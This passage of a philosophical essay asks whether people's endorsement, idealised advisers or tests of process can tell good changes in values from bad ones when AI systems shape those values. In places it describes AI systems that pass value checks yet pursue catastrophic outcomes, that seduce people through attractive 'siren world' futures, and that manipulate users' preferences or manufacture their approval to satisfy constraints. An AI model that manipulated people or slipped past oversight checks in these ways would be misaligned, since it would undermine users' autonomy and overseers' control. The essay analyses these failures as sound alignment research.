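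One commenter thought the problem came from imagining a single mind in isolation. In human society, someone with a new moral idea can ask the majority whether it seems better than what they already believe. A designer could likewise keep one copy of an AI's values as a reference and compare later versions with it. Armstrong replied that groups also converge, sometimes badly, and that nobody has explained why human discussion works in enough detail to expect the same from a group of AIs. Comparing versions would reveal that a value had been lost, but not whether losing it was a mistake.

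One commenter in the thread defended self-referential tests, saying that nobody had ever claimed they were the whole point of friendly AI, but that passing them is a necessary condition that many designs fail. The commenter added that designers could look for values that meet this condition without letting an AI revise itself until it stops changing. Someone then asked why the condition was necessary, since humans are tolerably friendly and don't meet it. The reply was that an AI can change itself far more effectively than people can.

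Armstrong's complaint applies fully to stepwise endorsement. Anchored endorsement escapes it and resembles one of his suggested remedies, not moving too far from the starting point. But the outcome then depends entirely on the starting group, which in the Reid family's case includes the grandfather.

### A circle or a gap

Whether the argument shows that the criterion is circular depends on how the criterion is used. As an account of what makes preferences good, it is strictly circular. Suppose a preference is good exactly when everyone with good preferences would endorse it. This definition holds if Gandhi's preference is the only good one, and also if the paperclip maximiser's is, so it doesn't determine which of them is good.

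But a definition can mention itself without being empty. For example, your ancestors are your parents and the parents of your ancestors. This definition works because it starts with your parents. Anchored endorsement also has a starting point, the people alive today. An AI can work out their rankings with some normative assumptions and apply the rule without asking which preferences are good.

As a rule of conduct, the criterion is incomplete but not circular. It lacks a reason to start with present agents and a way to decide which of their endorsements to exclude. It becomes circular only if its defenders say that later preferences are good because the right people endorse them, and that these are the right people because their preferences are good. How much the gap matters depends on how much of a theory of value is needed to fill it.

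### How much of a standard a veto needs

The criterion may presuppose very little about which preferences are good. A parent can keep bleach away from a toddler without a theory of nutrition. Likewise, designers could let present agents decide nearly everything and add a veto on a few plainly bad changes, such as making children cruel. They would not need to know which preferences are best or to compare two decent ones.

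Dale and Saad support this approach by claiming that an AI given an argument for changing its values should err towards changing them too little. A powerful AI that wrongly keeps its values may leave time for correction, but one that wrongly changes them could do something irreversible. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who must avoid fatal mistakes and can grow out of the rest.

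Dale and Saad suggest a "parliament" of AIs with very different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. In their illustration, designers give three copies of GPT-4 the roles of a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. The designers present the parliament with invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and the parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against. Dale and Saad offered this as a sketch and did not run it. To judge the result, the designers need to know that the killing would be wrong, but that takes much less than a complete moral theory.

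A veto this rough may fail against a powerful optimiser. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model people who check an AI's values before deploying it. The world has a finite number of possible states. People assign each state *x* a value *f*(*x*), and the AI assigns it a value *g*(*x*), both between 0 and 1. The AI passes the check if *f* and *g* differ in at most a fraction β of the states. The function *g* is catastrophic if an AI pursuing it with ever greater power is certain to drive human value down to its minimum.

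In their example, an AI sets two railway switches, which gives four possible states:

| State | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, but it will still crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people value some states more than others and consider none perfect, a catastrophic *g* can pass the check whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. The check is therefore safe only if it allows no disagreement. With ten switches, there are 1,024 states, and an error about just one of them can be catastrophic.

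The result is milder if people consider some states perfect. If *f* takes at least three different values and *k* states have the value 1, a catastrophic *g* can pass only when

β ≥ (*k* + 1)/(number of states).

For instance, if people gave a perfect 1 to the first two rows in the table, *g* would count as catastrophic only if it were wrong about three of the four states, scoring both perfect states too low and the crash too high. A *g* that just gave the crash the same score as the perfect states would not count as catastrophic, but an AI using it might still crash the trains.

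These theorems show what can slip through a check, but not how often, and they concern unlimited optimisation. A veto also differs from the check in the model because it removes options and does not set the AI's goal. The danger remains if the AI is optimising hard for some other goal and the veto fails to rule out a harmful way of reaching it. The tutor might obey a ban on teaching hatred and still frighten children because it finds that fear improves their marks. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick an action from the best few per cent instead of the very best. A short list of forbidden changes may therefore be a sufficient standard for an assistant that optimises only modestly, but an AI that searches very widely would need a nearly complete list, and writing a complete list starts to look like specifying values.

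### Mutual adjustment of judgements

Another reply is that the standard does come from the same people whose preferences it judges, but that this is not a fault. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which a person's general principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together, after she has revised each in the light of the other. The children's mother might believe that loyalty to family comes first, and also that no child should hate another child she has never met. These beliefs conflict in the feud. She could qualify the principle or give up the judgement, and she will probably keep whichever seems more secure after she has thought about other cases.

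Justification here runs in both directions, as it does in a crossword. Each answer supports the ones that cross it, and this is not a vicious circle because each answer also has some support from its own clue. Similarly, some ethical judgements are credible before any principle supports them. The mother can be fairly sure, without a theory, that it is bad to teach children to hate. An endorsement rule could use her values in this way, to judge proposed changes and to let some of her values correct others.

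Armstrong's objection still stands, because reflective equilibrium is on his list. The grandfather can reach equilibrium too, by dropping every scruple that gets in the way of the feud. Rawls wanted to begin only with considered judgements, the ones people make when they are calm and have nothing to gain. This restriction helps, but the grandfather may be calm, and the restriction is itself a filter on endorsements.

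A commenter on Armstrong's post denied that a person could become consistent by discarding a value, because the result would be inconsistent with the morality she started from, and she could notice the disagreement and repair it. Someone replied that people are easy to seduce, that certain AIs might be too, and that "Defining what is a legit change and what isn't is the challenge here." The commenter's example shows how hard this can be. He said Westerners mostly stopped honouring their ancestors because it was expensive, although the value was consistent with their others. Somebody else thought they had stopped because they no longer believed the dead existed. The change in behaviour is the same whether a value wore away through neglect, as in the first account, or people corrected a mistake, as in the second.

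The seduction need not involve lies. In the same thread, Armstrong described an AI that picks out possible futures by its own criteria and describes them truthfully to people, who make the final choice. Some futures, which he called "siren worlds", will score very highly in this process and still be horrible. A sceptic objected that nobody could simulate a whole future in enough detail for this. Another commenter replied that people have embraced dictatorships based on much cruder visions. People who reach equilibrium with such an AI as their guide might endorse whatever it described most attractively.

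So mutual adjustment is not viciously circular, but it does need starting judgements that deserve some trust.

### Whether evolution undermines the starting point

Dale and Saad examine "evolutionary debunking arguments", which would take this trust away. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody slipped you a pill that made you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have had the same effect either way. According to these arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped people's ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

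In its most ambitious form, the argument implies that all human values are suspect and that we have no way to correct them. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help, because the engineer's judgement that the AI should do so is itself one of the suspect values. Every endorsement criterion would fail for the same reason, and so would every alternative.

Dale and Saad consider this version less plausible than narrower ones. When an argument would overturn a very large part of someone's beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs. The baobab case also depends on knowing what an untainted belief would be, which anyone can find out by checking where the trees grow.

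Some philosophers avoid the comparison by holding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as the facts of etiquette do. The origin of the attitudes would then not count against them. Dale and Saad reply that it still could. Suppose moral facts depend on the attitudes people would hold after full reflection with full information. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might abandon that belief after learning how it evolved. Evidence about its evolution would then be evidence against the belief, even on this view.

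Narrower debunking arguments look more useful to a defender of the criterion because they offer a reason to discount an endorsement without first judging the preference bad. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure for combining preferences might treat someone's preferences as inadmissible if debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders have thoroughly shaped them. The grandfather's preferences would be an obvious candidate.

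However, natural selection also shaped preferences that hardly anyone wants to discount. Dale and Saad warn that an AI trained to reject favouritism towards one's own species because it grew out of tribal instincts might also reject everything else that grew out of them, including the importance of friends and family. Judging by origin alone, the tutor would have to discount both the grandfather's hatred of the Moores and his love for his grandchildren.

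## Can better-informed endorsers supply the standard?

If the Reid children's uncle learned that the Moores never poisoned the family well, he might stop wanting the children to hate them, and the tutor wouldn't have to overrule him. This suggests that better-informed versions of people could judge future preferences instead of the people themselves. The AI would then act on idealised preferences, meaning what people would want with better information, reasoning or reflection.

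### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers developed this idea as a theory of what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Full-information accounts therefore base a person's good on what they would want if they knew what each option was like.

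In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version with an extra step. He imagined an adviser who is the same person, but fully and vividly informed about herself and her circumstances and free of errors in reasoning. On his account, what is good for the actual person is what this adviser would want her to want, not what the adviser wants for herself. The adviser may have no use for a first-aid course because she already knows everything in it, but she could still want her uninformed self to take one.

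If *p*\* is the adviser's ranking on the person's behalf, the endorsement criterion becomes *p*\*(X) ≥ *p*\*(Y). This makes the adviser's ranking a kind of privileged reward.

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would want to correct them. People change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If it did, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to fix. Sobel answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of their options. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, and they don't need to know the winner in advance. The answer works well for ice cream because tasting one flavour doesn't usually change what a person wants from the others.

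### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealisation to the whole of humanity and proposed the result as the starting goal of a very powerful AI. In his simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, while his "volition" is B. The AI would work out people's volitions by predicting what they would want if four things were true:

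- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
- They thought faster, so that they noticed better ways to get what they want.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition excludes it.
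- They had grown up further together, influencing one another as people do.

Knowing more would change the uncle's mind about the feud, but the grandfather already has the facts. If he wishes he were less hateful, the third condition may remove his hatred. If he is content with himself, his volition could still include the feud, and other people's volitions would have to outweigh it.

The AI would weigh how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would also trust a predicted wish less if the wish was hard to predict, self-contradictory, or hard to explain to the person today. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. For example, if there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value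 cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not urge people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

If humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI leaves the options open. If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict, it leaves the question pending, calls a programmer or shuts itself down, and it may conclude that humanity wants nothing coherent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later stated the condition more simply, saying that the AI does what most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want. For example, nearly all of them might want not to become paperclips, even if they disagreed about pizza toppings.

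Yudkowsky expected some disagreements to disappear as people learned more. He also thought hatreds would tend to cancel out, as when two families hate each other, while goodwill towards everyone would add up. But he admitted that if 80% of extrapolated people were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to guard against this with a list of rights because he expected at least three of any ten he wrote down to be wrong.

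He was also unsure about his own rules for agreement. If every large change needed broad support, people might be unable to replace a flawed starting design. He came to treat these rules as guesses about what people might choose, and wanted the first AI mainly to work out what sort of AI humanity would prefer.

Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge" as a safeguard, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves it or stops the AI. But this person would have to judge by present values, which extrapolation was meant to improve. Yudkowsky pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge from that year might have rejected the America of 2000 because of some of its best features.

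### Whether one adviser can compare different lives

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers choices like the one between a religious and a secular life. Whichever life someone chooses, she will come to value things she would not have valued in the other. Suppose Ruth, who is twenty, must choose between entering a convent and becoming a stock trader. A fully informed adviser would have to know what each life would be like for her.

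Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued in 1994 that no adviser could do this properly. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, divides the argument by how the adviser learns about the lives. If the adviser relies on descriptions, it may miss what can be learned only through experience. If it lives both lives in turn, it enters the convent with memories of the trading floor, and it may find the silence a relief because of those memories, which Ruth would not have.

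The adviser could instead forget each life before living the next. It would then judge each one from the inside, but its judgements might conflict:

| Who is judging | Convent | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser as a nun | 9 | 3 |
| The adviser as a trader | 2 | 8 |

If the two judgements count equally, both lives score 11. Any other weighting would break the tie, but the adviser can't work out which weighting to use by learning more about the lives.

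Human limits may also be part of what makes a life valuable to the person living it. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limits full information removes help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. Someone who remembers ten thousand marriages, for instance, may be unable to care about one of them as a husband or wife would.

Even if the adviser can compare the lives, Ruth may have no reason to listen. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Ruth may also have ideals that conflict with her current motives. If she is greedy but hopes to become generous, more information might only make her better at being greedy. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among her motives, so the informed Ruth would have them too. This connects the advice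 to what Ruth cares about, but it doesn't determine how much her ideal of generosity should count against her greed.

In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, which is more than anyone asks of ordinary moral judgement. A commenter adds that it is easy to rank a day spent reading a good book above a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. Another suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. A standard that leaves some lives unranked could still be useful, just as the word "bald" is useful even though it doesn't classify every head.

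These replies work for the easy comparisons. They help less if an AI has to choose between unfamiliar ways of life for future people, since many of those choices will be more like Ruth's. Other defenders replace the single adviser with a parliament of Ruths, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, who vote and bargain. No member then has to hold every experience, but someone still has to choose the members and the voting rule, and that choice can decide the result, since adding a second trader would break the tie.

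### Choosing how to idealise

Another objection is that different ways of idealising a person can produce different values, and there seems to be no neutral way to choose between them. This led one philosopher to doubt his long-held view that what people should value depends on what idealised versions of them would value.

People have a tangle of desires, principles and habits, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a consistent ranking. But nobody has a finished ranking to compare the result with. This problem doesn't arise for a paperclip maximiser whose goal is written in its code, because its designers could make it better informed while keeping that goal fixed.

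Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but turns most of its readers into egoists, and would do the same to Ruth, who is now an altruist. If her informed self has read everything, it has read the novel and become an egoist. Ruth would call this change brainwashing, and her egoist self would call it insight. Full information includes the fact that they disagree, but not which of them is right.

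Ruth could use her present views about how to reflect to choose a procedure, but she may be as torn about those as she is about the convent, and they could be mistaken. If her favourite method implied that she should give up friendship, she might reasonably doubt the method. Asking which procedure she would choose once idealised brings back the circularity objection, because the answer depends on how she was idealised.

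Yudkowsky avoids the circle by taking one step at a time. He says that people can ask what they would count as wise if they knew more, though not if they were wiser, and then let those better-informed selves define wisdom for the next step. One reader of the philosopher's objection defended something similar, in which a person improves in small, fairly safe steps and each improved self approves the next step. He conceded that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting wishes. The method is stepwise endorsement in simulation, so it can also drift as Clara's taste in books did.

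### The same two arguments in opposite orders

Suppose an AI could raise a generation who don't want to mourn their dead, and Irene has to decide whether to endorse this. She will hear two arguments:

- Mourning causes suffering and brings nobody back. People should trust general principles, such as reducing suffering, over their gut reactions.
- Imagine a mother who shrugs at her child's funeral and asks about lunch. Something is clearly wrong, and people should trust reactions to cases like this over any general principle.

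Irene first gives principles and cases a weight of 0.5 each. The change scores +10 by her principles and −10 by her reactions to cases, so her total is 0. She finds an argument more persuasive when she already trusts the kind of reason it uses. Each argument raises the weight on its own kind of reason by 0.4 times its current value and lowers the other weight by the same amount.

| What she hears first | Weight on principles after one argument | After both | Final score |
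|---|---|---|---|
| The argument from principle | 0.70 | 0.58 | 5.8 − 4.2 = +1.6 |
| The argument from the funeral | 0.30 | 0.42 | 4.2 − 5.8 = −1.6 |

Irene endorses the change if she hears about the principle first and rejects it if she hears about the funeral first, although she ends up with the same information either way. Repeating the arguments in the same order widens the gap, and after a second round her scores are about +4.7 and −4.7.

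It is not obviously irrational to give less weight to an argument from gut reactions after finding good reason to distrust them. A defender who calls this a bias, and says that an idealised Irene would not be affected by the order of the arguments, needs to know how much weight each kind of reason deserves, which is what the two arguments are about. The ice-cream test does not help, because the equivalent of cleaning Irene's palate would be making her forget the first argument.

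### What idealisation can still do

Idealisation can still remove plain errors, such as the uncle's belief about the well. But this assumes that the AI can correct a belief without also changing the values behind it. The AI could show him a chemist's report on the well or an hour of film of the Moore children crying. Both are truthful, but the film may also change his values.

A cautious AI could also act only where different procedures agree. Irene's two orders give opposite results, so the AI would leave mourning alone. If someone proposed making people want to eat bricks, almost any plausible procedure would reject the plan, so the AI could rule it out with some confidence.

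This reply gives each procedure a veto, so someone has to decide which procedures to include, as with vetoes for a person's possible selves. Yudkowsky thought programmers could try a few definitions of what humanity wants until one gave a coherent answer, but he suggested a limit of about three, since someone who tried sixteen would be close to choosing the answer themselves. Acting only when the procedures agree also assumes that they don't share a mistake and that doing nothing is safe when they disagree.

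Designers who don't want to pick one procedure could give each a probability. If they give 60% to hearing the principle first and 40% to hearing about the funeral first, Irene's expected score is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.32, and the AI may go ahead. If they swap the probabilities, the score is −0.32 and the AI may not go ahead. This is more honest than pretending to know the right order, but the designers' probabilities now decide whether the AI may act. Averaging the scores also requires that a point mean the same to both versions of Irene.

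The philosopher who doubted idealisation concluded that people should treat their idealised selves as advisers without final authority. Ruth can consult the nun, the trader and the egoist, then decide whom to trust. This may be good advice for Ruth, but it returns the decision to present agents as they are, so the grandfather can listen to every better version of himself and still choose the feud.

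### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as a partial solution. Informed preferences can account for changes that happen because people correct a false belief, discover what they enjoy or think harder about what they want. They don't settle what an AI should do about genuine value change, as when people's values drift, or when people deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. In such cases the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones, so how informed they are gives no reason to favour either.

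Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving AI systems norms suited to their social roles, and think some current training already does this. Developers often ask people which of a chatbot's answers is more helpful, harmless or truthful. These are judgements about what makes a good answer, which may differ from what people would enjoy reading.

For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants, and when her options are hard to compare, it helps her choose without pretending to know which is best. It respects her values and lets them develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so if an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might try to calm him and might refuse to help.

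If the norms of a tutor's role rule out teaching children to hate, the Reid tutor can turn the grandfather down without adding up the family's preferences or simulating wiser versions of its members. But in a town where everyone honours feuds, people may think a good tutor keeps them going. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the norms, which would include the Moores, whom a vote among the Reids leaves out. But someone still has to decide who has a stake and what makes an agreement fair, and children not yet born can't take part.

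The norms also have to cover changes in preference. An assistant helping Irene should tell her both arguments and leave the decision to her, but it has to tell her one of them first, and the order may influence what she comes to prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant lets values change through "normatively acceptable" kinds of exploration, reflection, choice or drift. They acknowledge that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes, but the assistant needs some way to do this to follow the norm against manipulation.

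## Can good changes be recognised by how they come about?

People who disagree about which preferences are good may still agree that some ways of producing them are bad. If one tutor persuaded a child through open argument and another frightened the child into the same opinion, most people would object only to the second tutor. Designers using a test of process would judge a preference by how it came about, whatever its content. If such a test worked, an assistant could avoid manipulating people without having a list of good values.

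### Three people who come to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, makes the same argument from the premises that human values can change, that only some changes are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them.

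Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of an institution. Her examples all end with the same harmless taste:

- Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it, and they work on her.
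- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Elsa's, even though both came to love jazz. Ammann explains the difference by self-determination, meaning how far a person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose.

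Finley's case is less clear. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company picked the videos mainly for profit, and picking videos this way can encourage compulsive viewing. Finley also had nothing like Daniel's suspicion that jazz had something to offer. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such a suspicion a "proleptic" reason, one based on a value that a person can't yet fully grasp.

An AI could cause illegitimate change by trying to predict what people want. An assistant that has to guess its user's dinner order will guess better if she always wants a burger and fries, so it may gain by narrowing her tastes. A commenter objected that most recommender systems are myopic, and that clickbait may even make people less predictable. Ammann agreed that prediction alone doesn't create the pressure to narrow tastes, which also depends on firms that profit from predictable customers.

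Preventing legitimate change is easier to overlook. Suppose an assistant had chosen Daniel's music according to his ratings. He would have given jazz a low score, the assistant would have stopped playing it, and he would have kept his old taste without knowing what he had missed. Ammann also worries about "value collapse", in which stating values too explicitly makes people less open to exploring what the statement leaves out. By her standard, an AI that leaves everyone's values unchanged can still do harm, whereas doing nothing always passes under the rule that gives every possible self a veto.

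### Changes that people want but cannot steer

One reader of Ammann's posts thought a change could fail her test and still be acceptable. A person and their idealised self might both endorse a change that the person couldn't turn back from once it had started. The reader compared this to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann saw the appeal of this, since people are sometimes better off if they commit themselves for a while. But she doubted that each person has a single idealised self, or that anyone knows what it would accept.

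Another reply doesn't rely on idealised selves. Suppose Daniel books a month-long jazz retreat and asks the organisers not to let him leave early. He can't change the plan during the retreat, but he directed the process when he chose it. He knew how long it would last and what it would involve, and he will regain control at the end. If designers apply the test to the whole plan, including his decision to give up control, the retreat passes. Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for fast food could pass too, provided she can cancel it with, say, a week's notice.

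Elsa's cult can't use this defence, even if she signed a consent form on the first day, because she didn't know about the drugs and the cult never meant to return control to her. The defence is also weaker for permanent changes. Someone who decides to have a child can't undo the decision later or know beforehand what she will come to care about. Becoming a parent would be illegitimate if every legitimate change had to be reversible.

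A person may also endorse the result of a change that comes about in a bad way. Suppose Elsa had always wished she loved jazz, and a friend secretly put a drug in her tea that made her love it. She would approve of the new taste both before and after, but wishing for the result didn't give anyone permission to drug her. The friend could easily have asked first, and if she would have refused, her wish to love jazz doesn't excuse him.

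It isn't always possible to ask people before changing their preferences. Ammann considers a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. Her test forbids pressing it unless each person could somehow back out. She accepts that the test will sometimes rule out good changes, because she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse ones. Whether this trade-off is a good one depends largely on how often the people who could press such buttons would be right about the results.

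The test also permits some bad changes. The Reids' grandfather could deepen his hatred of the Moores just as Daniel developed his love of jazz, by following a suspicion that there was more to hate and staying free to stop. This doesn't refute Ammann, who claims only that the process makes a moral difference, but it means a test of process can't identify good preferences by itself. Children are a further difficulty because they can't direct their own upbringing, whether or not an AI takes part in it. Ammann lists parenting and education among the cases her account still has to deal with.

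### Someone who approves because the change worked

Elsa now loves jazz and is grateful to the cult. She may say that she could leave whenever she liked, and in a sense she could, because nobody locks the door. But the cult has changed what she would choose to do, so her approval and her freedom to leave now are both poor evidence that she directed the process.

Philosophers and economists discussed this problem long before it came up for AI. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster wrote about the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because the fox's wants adjust, without his intending it, to what he can get. (Von Weizsäcker uses the word more broadly, and approvingly.) Elster contrasted adaptive preferences with deliberate "character planning", as when someone trains herself to be content with less.

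He also proposed that a change in the available options should not reverse an autonomous preference. Suppose the tenant prefers small flats while she can afford nothing else, and prefers large ones again as soon as she gets a raise. Her liking for small flats was probably sour grapes. But this condition only detects adaptations that wear off. If the assistant has persuaded her thoroughly, she will turn down the larger flat after her raise, and her preference will look like one she learned from experience.

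The philosopher John Christman looked at the history of a desire instead. On his 1991 account, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. A lack of resistance doesn't count if something impaired her ability to reflect or if she was deceiving herself. Elsa's gratitude doesn't count, because the drugs impaired her reflection. The tenant's contentment doesn't count either if she would have objected had she noticed what the assistant was doing. An assistant could use this test in advance by telling her what it planned to do and seeing whether she minded.

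But people sometimes come to value what they once resisted. Suppose Oscar's parents made him practise the piano for years while he protested, and he is now glad they did. On the 1991 account, his love of the piano isn't his own. Christman later changed the test to whether a person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected, free of distorting influences, on how she acquired it. This works better for Oscar, but the judgement now comes after the change, so the test depends on showing that Elsa's reflection is distorted and Oscar's isn't.

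The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open, should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is straightforward to apply when someone already has a clear preference, such as a driver who wants the shortest route, or wants help with self-control. In 2018 Sunstein acknowledged that it may give no single answer when the nudge itself forms the preference. If one savings plan turns a worker into a contented saver and another turns her into a contented spender, she may judge herself better off under either. For such cases, he suggested examining people's welfare directly, which requires an account of what is good for them, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to make an active choice.

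The table applies these tests to three people who all approve of how they turned out. It assumes that the tenant's new contentment is thorough and that she would have objected to the assistant's method.

| Test | Elsa | The contented tenant | Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the person direct the process? (Ammann) | No | No | No |
| Does the preference survive new options? (Elster) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
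| Would the person have accepted the process at the time? (Christman, 1991) | No | No | No |
| Does the person accept the process on undistorted reflection? (Christman, later) | Probably not | Depends on how she takes the news | Yes |
| Does the person feel better off afterwards? (one reading of Sunstein) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many people would side with Oscar's parents, but not with the cult or the assistant. Only Christman's later test can give that result, and only if someone can tell when a person's reflection is undistorted. People may also side with the parents simply because they think playing the piano is worthwhile. If so, they are judging the content of the preference rather than how it came about.

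### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to build several such tests into an AI. They regard some influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and want to control how it unfolds. Their model resembles Carroll and colleagues' model, but it separates a person's beliefs from her preferences and divides the preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The AI's actions can change the beliefs and every layer of preferences, and so can the design of the interface, which people control.

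The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole course of events, τ. Nobody can observe well-being directly, so the AI works from an estimate. It may use only policies that meet a set of constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences, although designers would have to set their details:

- Inner coherence limits the total conflict between the person's layers of preference.
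- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she is, looking back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the AI to increase the expected factual error in any belief that shapes her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

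Let θₕ be her preferences at the final step, and let *D*(τ; θₕ) be her dissatisfaction with τ according to those preferences. It is high if she would prefer some readily available alternative. The reflective endorsement constraint is

*D*(τ; θₕ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that designers are willing to tolerate.

We can try this on the tenant. At first she scores the larger flat 10 and the smaller one 4, but once the assistant has made her content, she scores them 6 and 9. Suppose the assistant could get her either flat, and let *D* be the score of the better flat minus the score of the one she ends up in.

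| What the assistant does | Her final score for her home | Her final score for the better flat | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds her the larger flat | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Makes her content with the small flat | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Leaves her in the small flat, unchanged | 4 | 10 | 6 |

With a tolerance of 1, the constraint allows the assistant either to find her the larger flat or to make her content, and forbids it to leave her as she is. The constraint can't distinguish approval that the assistant earned from approval it manufactured, because *D* contains only her final preferences. Optimising for final reward has the same fault. A constraint doesn't reward the assistant for changing her, but it can still push the assistant to do so, because changing her mind is the easier way to comply if the larger flat is hard to find.

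Kanwal and Tran say they chose a single final moment for simplicity, and that designers could instead require endorsement over a period. This would help if the period began before the assistant started persuading the tenant, when she rated the small flat 6 points below the larger one and so would have rejected the plan to make her content. It wouldn't help if the period covered only the last few months, after the assistant had finished persuading her.

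### Whether the other constraints close the gap

Bounded influence does the most to prevent manufactured approval. Let Δₜ be the distance between the person's expected preferences at step *t* under the AI's policy and under the baseline policy. The constraint sets a limit on each step and on the total:

Δₜ ≤ δ for every *t*, and Σ Δₜ ≤ *B*.

If making the tenant content shifts her preferences by 5 units and δ is 2, the assistant is not allowed to do it. But a shift within the limit can still reverse her preference when she is nearly undecided. If she scores the larger flat 7 and the small one 6.5, lowering the first score by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5 is enough. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits only her distance from the baseline at each moment. It therefore treats a sudden jump of 2 units the same as a slow drift that reaches 2.

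The formula also compares averages. An assistant that had an equal chance of giving the tenant a craving for crowds or for solitude might leave her expected preferences unchanged, so Δₜ would be zero even though she was certain to change. And because the formula adds up every step, a change adds more to the total the longer it lasts. With monthly steps, a shift of 2 units adds 24 if it lasts a year and 120 if it lasts five. A limit low enough to prevent years of manipulation could therefore also prevent a good teacher from having a lasting effect.

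Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational AI could use a human tutor as its baseline. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, as with addiction or discrimination, so designers have to decide which developments are harmful. Whatever the baseline, the formula has no term for how a change comes about, so Daniel and Elsa use up the same amount if their preferences move equally far at the same times.

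Inner coherence may even favour Elsa over Daniel. Suppose an AI guided both of them. Daniel spends six weeks torn between boredom and the hope of appreciating jazz, with 2 points of conflict each week, or 12 in total. The cult's methods give Elsa 4 points in the first week and none afterwards, because her wants, identity and values now all agree. If the limit is 5 points in total, only Elsa's path is acceptable.

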